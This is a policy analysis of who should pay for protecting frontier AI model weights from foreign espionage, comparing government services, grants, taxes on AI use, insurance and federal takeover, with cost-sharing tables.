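A developer with a defense contract is eligible for NSA's services. In July 2025, the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Meta was not among them, but a company can also qualify through a subcontract. A developer with no defense work may still benefit indirectly if it rents computers from a large cloud provider that NSA shares intelligence with.

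Anthropic's case shows that this route is fragile. In February 2026, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk because Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on some military uses of its models. Anthropic said it opposed domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and the company sued, calling the measures illegal retaliation.

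L'Antidiplomatico's *La NSA perde l'accesso a uno strumento chiave di IA*, an Italian summary of New York Times coverage, reports that NSA lost access in June to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, which it had been using to find software flaws. Other parts of the government reportedly kept using Anthropic's systems, so the company may have remained eligible for NSA's help.

The dispute had nothing to do with how well Anthropic guarded its weights, and their theft would harm the country just as much after the company lost its contracts as before. Tying protection to contracts makes sense for a parts supplier because the secrets at risk belong to the military, but a frontier developer's most valuable secret is its own.

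### What a clearance would and would not cover

A company can get a facility clearance only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it for work that requires classified information. The government then investigates the employees who need access to that information. An engineer who can copy a commercial model's weights but never sees classified information has no reason to go through this process.

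Giving every such engineer a clearance would be difficult because clearances normally go only to American citizens. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, cites an estimate that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American companies earned their first degrees in China. Mahmood infers that these researchers are probably Chinese nationals, but some will have become American citizens since, and a degree from China is not evidence of disloyalty. Still, a developer that required clearances for all sensitive work could lose many of its best researchers or have to move them to other projects.

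The government could avoid this problem by comparing employees' names with its intelligence files and telling the company about serious concerns, without granting anyone access to classified information. This would cost less than a full investigation, but the company might have to act on a warning without seeing the evidence for it, and an employee might lose their job without being able to answer the accusation.

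### Testing a model for danger

Frontier developers have their closest regular contact with the government through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI evaluates advanced models and helps develop voluntary standards. It has worked with national laboratories on tests that use classified data to check whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency does similar work with Anthropic on nuclear risks, according to CSET.

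In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to evaluate the most powerful models of Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. WOKV's *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness* reports that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website.

The June executive order added a classified test of models' hacking abilities. A model that passes a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can choose to give the government access before release. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says this period could last up to 30 days, and that the order requires no license or prior approval. The Treasury helps lead both the test and the voluntary framework, as explained by Horizon Launchpad, in *Who’s doing what on AI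 security in the US government?*

These tests do not protect the company, because they cover the model and not the network where its weights are stored. If evaluators find that a model can break into power stations, they learn that a thief would want its weights. To learn that a contractor's laptop can reach the server holding those weights, someone would have to attack the company's network with its permission. The two kinds of testing could work together, since the first would show which models deserve the most expensive protection.

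CAISI could take on more of the second task. CSET suggested that CAISI and the intelligence agencies, especially NSA, explore working together to help developers reach the highest levels of security. It also noted that CAISI's early successes came on a low budget. CAISI's small staff of AI evaluators could coordinate such an effort, but most of the people who know how foreign intelligence services break into networks work elsewhere.

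### The task forces of autumn 2026

Two new federal bodies deal with advanced AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". One of them, the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates policy across the government. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is also director of national intelligence, so he oversees the agencies that know most about foreign spies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious groups.

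At its first meeting, the Force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. A presidential advisory council will study AI risks. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that gives the Force 120 days to report to the president. Even if the 120 days began with the executive order of September 29, the report would not be due until late January 2027.

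The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI developers to report security breaches to the government. Reporting would cost taxpayers little and would help agencies warn other developers about an intruder, though the company would bear the legal work and embarrassment.

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force by a memorandum of October 13 and announced it on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the group will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, sort out overlapping investigations and recommend enforcement priorities. It will also work with the Super Intelligence Force, write guidance for prosecutors and advise on new laws.

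The Justice Department's task force on AI misuse includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division and has absorbed an AI task force from January, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Federal prosecutors should, if asked, notify the task force when they open an AI-related investigation and before they bring charges. This could help investigators notice that an approach to an engineer in San Francisco resembles one made in New York.

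Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche's promise to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". But the memorandum offers developers no inspections, staff vetting or network monitoring. Prosecution can remove a spy from a company and discourage others who live in the United States, but it does much less to deter a hacker working from a government office abroad.

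### Counterintelligence after the July hearing

Like the former officials who testified to Congress in July 2026, David Feith wants American counterintelligence to focus more on private companies. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he said that during the Cold War the most sensitive technology was mostly in government laboratories, military sites and a limited set of defense companies. Much of it is now in AI companies, chip factories and start-ups, so he wants a new "counterintelligence map".

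The task forces respond to part of that complaint by bringing agencies together, but neither appears to have produced a counterintelligence plan for AI companies. The National Counterintelligence Strategy from ODNI, the office Clayton directs, dates from 2024 and sets priorities for the whole country. ODNI also issues bulletins to help organizations protect themselves.

Companies do much of the security work themselves. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, describes a woman who approached a Google AI engineer at a gym in New York and met him again near his hotel the next day. He reported her, and Google's security team told him she was very probably a spy. A team member said suspected cases like this had almost doubled in a year. Google can teach its staff to report such encounters, but it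 cannot tap the woman's phone or find out who sent her.

The government's record on technology theft is mixed. The administration disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments had set up under President Biden to stop theft of advanced technology and export violations. The strike force had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024. The White House responds that counterintelligence arrests rose 42 percent in 2025, but that figure covers every kind of spying, so it does not show whether AI companies became safer.

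DCSA counted about 2,900 foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology from cleared companies and universities in fiscal year 2025, about 7 percent more than the year before. That count would not include attempts against a developer without a clearance, so the government may know less about spying on some frontier developers than about spying on a cleared maker of aircraft parts.

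Some help may also be secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with AI companies on undisclosed safety measures. Lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc". It is reasonable to keep the details of a defense secret, but secrecy makes it hard for Congress to tell whether developers already receive public help.

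### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways for the government and AI companies to improve security, and rated each on how much security it would achieve, how widely companies would comply, and how well it would limit the burden on industry. The ratings are their own judgments, based on case studies and interviews. The last column of the table below reverses their third rating, so "high" means a heavy burden.

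| Approach | Who would lead it | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Approval for sale to federal agencies | The government's purchasing agency | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Companies and agencies together | Low | Low | Low |

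The first approach needs an act of Congress. It would apply to every developer of high-risk models and make protection against foreign states a goal. Inspectors would visit, government teams would try to break in, and the institute could fine a company or suspend its operations. Presumably, taxpayers would pay for the inspectors and testing teams, and developers would pay for the defenses.

The second approach could be based on White House guidance and federal purchasing rules. A developer would hire an outside assessor and then sell to the government at an approved level of security, much as under CMMC. It could try to recover the cost through its prices. This approach would not reach developers that decided federal business was not worth the trouble or that the government had stopped buying from.

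Under the third option, developers would write the standards and presumably pay for the audits. They know their own systems best, but they might keep the requirements lenient to persuade others to join. A company that lost its certificate would mainly suffer damage to its reputation.

The fourth approach includes much of what a company cannot buy. Agencies would share intelligence, help write standards, and give developers more access to government penetration tests and staff vetting. RAND rates its security benefit "low" because it would improve only certain areas, and only at companies that chose to take part. The rating is a reason not to rely on such help alone, but it does not mean that the tests or vetting would be ineffective. RAND also includes government penetration tests in its strictest approach.

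How much it matters that some companies decline voluntary help depends on how the thief chooses its targets. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 41 percent. Halving the risk at four of the developers would reduce that to 27 percent, and halving it at all five would reduce it to 23 percent, so a voluntary program that one company declined would still achieve most of the possible benefit. But a foreign service that needs only one of the models can concentrate on the company that declined, and protecting the other four could then lose most of its benefit.

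### What other proposals would have the public pay for

Most of the other proposals give less detail about budgets than about what agencies would do, so the division of costs below is based on the jobs assigned to each agency.

| Proposal | Public expense | Developers' expense | Does it need a new law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Intelligence sharing, security advice and research | Putting the advice into practice | Mostly no |
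| The Cipher Brief | A lead agency, classified briefings and special services | Their own defenses, and perhaps part of shared monitoring | No for naming a sector, but new services need money |
| America First Policy Institute | NSA attack exercises and information sharing | Meeting minimum standards | Yes for the standards and for whistleblower protection |
| OpenAI | Help for cyber defenders and stronger public institutions | Securing the systems they control | Yes for binding requirements |

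CSET's proposal would be the quickest to start. It points out that agencies have long run secure facilities and can share what they have learned even when the underlying intelligence is too sensitive to share. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could serve as the agencies' single point of contact. CSET also wants the Pentagon's research agency and its counterpart in the intelligence community to fund work on letting customers use a model without exposing its weights. IAPS (2025) asked the government to pay for model security research that companies overlook, and the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) called for ambitious public research projects on AI security.

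The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes that the president declare AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector. A lead agency would then offer developers services modeled on CRISP, the electric utilities' shared monitoring program. If those services also copied CRISP's funding model, developers would pay part of the cost.

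The article's most distinctive concern is that Chinese hackers could come to know more than American officials do about models that companies use internally and have not released. Regular briefings from developers would reduce that risk at little expense, though each official briefed would become another target for spies. Designating a new critical infrastructure sector would not immediately add staff. CISA already struggles to serve the existing sectors, and a new lead agency would have to hire people who understand AI systems.

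Mahmood's brief asks Congress to have the Pentagon impose minimum security standards on all American AI developers, including those that sell nothing to the military. This is notable because the brief comes from the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, and the administration generally opposes AI regulation. Mahmood also wants the NSA to attack companies in exercises, for example by secretly corrupting a model's training data to see whether the developer notices. A company could agree to such an exercise without a new law if the NSA had the authority and staff to run it.

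OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accepts that governments should require developers to secure their systems. This position is partly self-interested, because a company that has already spent heavily on security gains when its rivals must do the same. But it suggests that at least one large developer does not consider a legal requirement ruinous.

In the latest proposal, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility and no longer leave it to business judgment. As the title suggests, they look to the president for action first.

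### What only Congress can do

In the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for certain AI technologies. Mahmood criticizes the act for setting no deadline to put the framework into effect and for covering only companies that contract directly with the military. Congress could fix both problems in a later defense bill, but the next one has stalled in the Senate.

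Agencies can share intelligence, publish advice and test a willing company without waiting for that bill. Only a law can bind every developer, including one that wants nothing from the government. A general duty to report breaches would probably need a law too. It is less clear whether government vetting of engineers who do no classified work would need one. RAND treats such vetting as a possible form of voluntary collaboration, but Congress might have to authorize it and would certainly have to pay for it if developers did not.

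In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a narrower law that would have required developers to disclose their safety tests and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold supports disclosure but argues, correctly, that it cannot stop espionage. Congress could still use the published plans to see which developers have promised too little.

Supporters of legislation also say that it would last longer than a presidential initiative. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. The strike force supports her point, since one administration created it and another disbanded it. But the lapses of the information-sharing act show that a law doesn't guarantee steady help either. A law that promised developers vetting or penetration tests would also need enough funding, and someone would still have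 to decide whether taxpayers or developers should pay.

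## How well each arrangement fits a frontier AI developer

Guards can search airline passengers without knowing how to fly a plane, but protecting an AI model is harder to separate from building it, because researchers need to use the same weights that a thief wants to copy. Differences like this help show which of the older arrangements would suit an AI developer.

The closest published comparison is by Mitch and colleagues, who applied lessons from seven American security regimes to AI developers but did not cover airport screening or terrorism insurance. They could not tell which regime produces the best security, because companies publish so little about security performance. The scores below are therefore judgments, and someone who weighs the tests differently could prefer another arrangement.

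### Six tests

- Is there a payer who cannot leave? Electricity customers have only one power line, but AI customers can switch to a rival's model. Taxpayers cannot leave, although Congress can stop spending their money.
- Can the protected task be separated from the business? TSA took over checkpoints without running the airlines. At an AI developer, security affects which programs researchers may run.
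- Does the state have the skill? American agencies know how foreign spies work, but they have much less experience of training frontier models.
- Are there few enough recipients for intensive help? The defense industrial base has more than 100,000 companies, while the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers.
- Can money repair the loss? An insurance payment can rebuild a factory, but it cannot retrieve a copied model.
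- Can it start quickly? *AI Security Priorities* estimates that developers could reach SL4 in two to three years with private investment. It expects SL5 to take at least five years and to require help from national security agencies, which would miss the SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029.

The facts about AI developers are the same for every arrangement, so the scores depend on how much each arrangement relies on them.

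| Arrangement | Payer who cannot leave | Separable task | State skill | Few recipients | Repairable loss | Quick start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free services | Good: taxpayers cannot leave, though budgets can shrink. | Good: agencies can test and advise without running the company. | Good: agencies give what they know best. | Good: a few teams could serve every developer. | Good: the help aims to prevent theft. | Fair: agencies can start now but lack staff. |
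| Grants | Good: taxpayers provide the money. | Good: the developer still runs its own systems. | Fair: officials must judge unfamiliar equipment. | Good: officials can examine each purchase. | Good: the money buys prevention. | Fair: some of the equipment does not exist yet. |
| State guards at the company's expense | Fair: the developer must pay only if a law says so. | Fair: guards can protect doors but not research networks. | Fair: the state knows buildings better than AI clusters. | Good: there are few sites to guard. | Good: guards prevent theft. | Fair: Britain has a suitable force, but America would need a new one. |
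| Company pays | Fair: it can refuse a contract but not a general law. | Good: the developer protects its own systems. | Poor: the company cannot buy state intelligence elsewhere. | Good: a few inspectors could check everyone. | Good: the company pays for prevention. | Fair: contract terms can change faster than laws. |
| Charge on AI use | Poor: customers can switch unless every seller must charge. | Good: collecting money does not interfere with research. | Fair: officials would have to define and measure AI use. | Good: there are few large sellers to audit. | Good: the charge can fund prevention. | Poor: Congress would have to create it. |
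| Federal takeover | Good: taxpayers fund the agency. | Poor: security runs through research and data centers. | Fair: agencies can keep secrets but do not build frontier models. | Good: five developers are fewer than 400 airports. | Good: the agency tries to prevent theft. | Poor: it needs legal authority, staff and buildings. |
| Contractors under federal control | Good: taxpayers fund the contract. | Poor: no contract can list every security decision. | Fair: officials must supervise work they may not understand. | Good: officials can supervise a few contracts closely. | Good: the contractor tries to prevent theft. | Fair: security companies exist, but the program does not. |
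| Cover for catastrophic losses | Fair: developers can decline insurance unless a law requires it. | Good: an insurer need not run anything. | Poor: nobody can reliably price stolen weights. | Poor: five customers are too few to spread the risk. | Poor: a payment does not retrieve the copy. | Fair: Congress could amend an existing program. |

Free services and grants have no poor scores, but even an arrangement that scores well might not pay for everything a developer needs.

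### A charge on AI use

Because AI customers can switch suppliers, a charge on them would have to be uniform and set by law, like the security fee on air tickets.

Several people have proposed taxes on AI use, mainly to replace lost tax revenue or help displaced workers. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban suggested a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei floated a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, and that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10 percent.

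Deciding what to tax is harder than calculating the rate. Raising $1 billion a year would require sales of 2 quadrillion tokens at a tax of 50 cents per million tokens, or about $33 billion of sales at a tax of 3 percent of revenue.

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI at the point of sale, where customers use it, so a developer could not escape the tax by moving a data center abroad. But Cuban would exempt open-source models and AI that runs on personal devices, which would let customers avoid the tax by using those instead.

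A country acting alone would face further problems. IPPR, a British think tank, warned that a British token tax could put British businesses at a disadvantage and would require continuous audits of foreign developers (The National, 2026). Audits would be easier for the United States because many leading developers are American, but its businesses would still pay a tax that foreign competitors did not.

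A charge on sales would also not cover models that a developer keeps for itself. Thiergart and colleagues see SL5 as most useful for a company close to automating AI research, when a model may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Such a model could need the strongest protection while earning nothing from customers.

Congress might also spend the money on something else, as it did with much of the air ticket fee. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a forecast that American payroll taxes will raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, compared with $404 billion from corporate taxes. If automation reduced payrolls, Congress would have a strong reason to spend any AI tax on social programs.

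Supporters of a charge can answer that few customers would switch models over a 3 percent charge, and that a law could cover every company selling to Americans. The law could also tax the computing power developers use internally. Supporters would still have to persuade Congress to reserve the money for security.

### Separating security from research

Under the draft SL5 standard, developers would train, run, fine-tune and study their most sensitive models inside the weight enclaves, using only approved code. A federal official who approved the code would effectively decide which experiments could go ahead. If approval took a week, a researcher who needed ten rounds of changes could lose more than two months.

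Guarding the building and vetting staff are easier to separate from research. British-style state guards could help, because good software is not enough if an intruder can reach the machines. But the developer would still be responsible for most of its network's defense.

A contractor would face the same problem as a federal agency, and would also need a contract that defined good security. Supporters could reply that the government should pay for results, by having its own hackers attack the developer and cutting the contractor's fee if they got in. Mitch and colleagues describe a CISA exercise against a federal agency that lasted eight months, while commercial tests typically last two or three. A long test like this would be the nearest equivalent to sending a fake bomb through an airport checkpoint, though it could still miss a weakness that a foreign service knew about.

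Supporters of a federal takeover go further, arguing that if security cannot be separated from the business, the state should run both. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a single government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. She notes that the president might try to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defense contracts, to create such a project, but that this use of the act is disputed. She takes no position on whether the project would be wise.

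This would solve the separation problem by taking over far more than security. It would also risk repeating the TSA's mistake of making one agency both operator and regulator. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with binding authority and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks. She warns that a badly secured project could damage national security more than the present system does.

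Two other proposals are more gradual or would give the government less control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies that would start as a pilot and expand if it worked. The Institute for Progress proposal for government-owned data centers includes pilot sites, which could be used to protect a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training. The government could provide these buildings without taking over the developers' research.

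### Insurance for stolen weights

Insurance works poorly for stolen weights because the worst harm may fall on people other than the developer, and compensating the developer would not restrain the thieves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to release models safely.

There are also too few developers to share the risk. If five of them each paid $100 million a year, an insurer would need 20 years of premiums to cover a single $10 billion theft. A government could advance the money, but it would still have to decide what the stolen weights were worth.

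Supporters of a backstop can reply that it should cover only losses that money can repair. If a foreign state's hackers destroyed a developer's computers, insurance could help the company replace them and keep serving customers. This is a reasonable use of insurance, but the developer would still have to pay to protect its weights.

### Help for a handful of companies

The small number of developers is the best reason to offer free services. Even if the government spent eight months a year on test attacks against each of five developers' networks, four full-time teams could do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that government assessments could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. CMMC's shortage of assessors supports that view.

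Government testing teams are in high demand and struggle to keep staff. Developers may worry that officials will see trade secrets or use the results to justify regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which government testers work openly alongside the company's defenders.

Staff vetting would help too, if agencies could manage the extra work. A former program that checked chemical plant workers against a terrorist watchlist identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. *AI Security Priorities* ranked government-style background checks as the tenth most cost-effective measure. But DCSA already has a large backlog of investigations, and checks without a formal clearance would require new legal authority.

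The state would also need to learn more about AI. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a Senate bill that would require developers to give NSA access to their frontier models. This access could help NSA judge which models most need protection, but NSA would learn little from it about the networks where developers store them.

Those who want the company to pay can answer that agencies could charge for vetting and testing, much as Britain charges nuclear operators for armed police. To stop developers from opting out, Belfield also suggests that the government could let only companies that follow its rules accumulate the chips needed to train frontier models.

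One argument for grants is that public money could help create security equipment that no developer can buy today. *AI Security Priorities* recommends direct funding, tax incentives and government purchases tied to verified security levels, so that developers do not bear a disproportionate share of national security costs. Three of its 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from these policies. They disclosed this interest, and independent reviewers checked the recommendations for bias.

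Each of these forms of help would favor the largest developers unless smaller companies with equally dangerous models could get it too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says that agencies may need to tailor security to a developer's internal systems, so a company that accepts help would probably have to let officials see some of those systems.

### Who would pay a $1 billion bill

Suppose one developer needs $1 billion of extra security a year: $100 million for intelligence and testing, $200 million for vetting and insider protection, and $700 million for facilities and hardware. The $200 million is split evenly between government vetting and the developer's own monitoring of staff. These figures are invented. Suppose also that the developer gets the same protection under every arrangement.

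The example also assumes that agencies charge full cost for their work unless the arrangement makes it free. The grant covers half the cost of facilities and hardware. When the company pays, it recovers a tenth of the bill through the prices it charges the government, which accounts for a tenth of its sales. Customers pay the whole bill through the charge on AI use. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

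| Arrangement | Intelligence and testing | Vetting and insider protection | Facilities and hardware | Taxpayers' total | Developer's total | Customers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free services | Taxpayers 100 | Taxpayers 100, developer 100 | Developer 700 | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| Grants | Developer 100 | Developer 200 | Taxpayers 350, developer 350 | 350 | 650 | 0 |
| State guards at the company's expense, with free intelligence | Taxpayers 100 | Developer 200 | Developer 700 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
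| Company pays | Taxpayers 10, developer 90 | Taxpayers 20, developer 180 | Taxpayers 70, developer 630 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Charge on AI use | Customers 100 | Customers 200 | Customers 700 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Federal takeover or federal contractors | Taxpayers 100 | Taxpayers 200 | Taxpayers 700 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover for catastrophic losses, in a year without a theft | Developer 100 | Developer 200 | Developer 700 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

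Under an arrangement of free services, the developer still pays 80 percent of the bill. Supporters can reply that most of that money goes to things a rich company can buy for itself, and that the public pays for intelligence and vetting, which aren't for sale.

Taxpayers spend $100 million both when the company pays and under the British-style arrangement. In the British version, they pay for intelligence and testing, whereas when the company pays, they cover a tenth of all costs, including buildings the developer might have paid for anyway.

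### Two combinations

Congress could require every frontier developer to meet a security standard and have agencies provide intelligence, testing and vetting for free. In the example, taxpayers would pay $200 million and the developer $800 million. This would use the state's skills without putting officials in charge of research, and no American developer could opt out. Agencies could begin helping willing companies before the law passed.

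It would not pay for research into secure chips that no manufacturer yet sells. A smaller developer with a dangerous model might also be unable to afford it, and might have to find investors, rent a secure site or stop training such models.

A second combination would add a uniform charge on AI use to pay for facilities and hardware. Suppose five developers each need $1 billion of protection and together sell $175 billion of AI services. A 2 percent charge would raise $3.5 billion, enough to cover facilities and hardware for all five. Taxpayers would pay another $1 billion for state services, and the developers would pay $500 million for their own staff monitoring.

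The government would have to pool the money, because a developer with $5 billion of sales would collect only $100 million from its own customers toward a $700 million facilities bill. Customers of larger companies would pay most of that bill. They might object to protecting their supplier's competitor, although they would also be safer if nobody stole its model.

Revenue from the charge would arrive gradually, while developers would have to pay for construction early. The Treasury could lend them the difference, but taxpayers would bear the risk that AI sales grew more slowly than expected. If sales fell by a tenth, the charge would raise $350 million less, and the facilities would still need guards and maintenance.

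Neither combination would compensate developers for slower research. If security rules made a $10 billion-a-year research program 5 percent less productive, the developer would lose the equivalent of $500 million a year on top of its share of the security costs.
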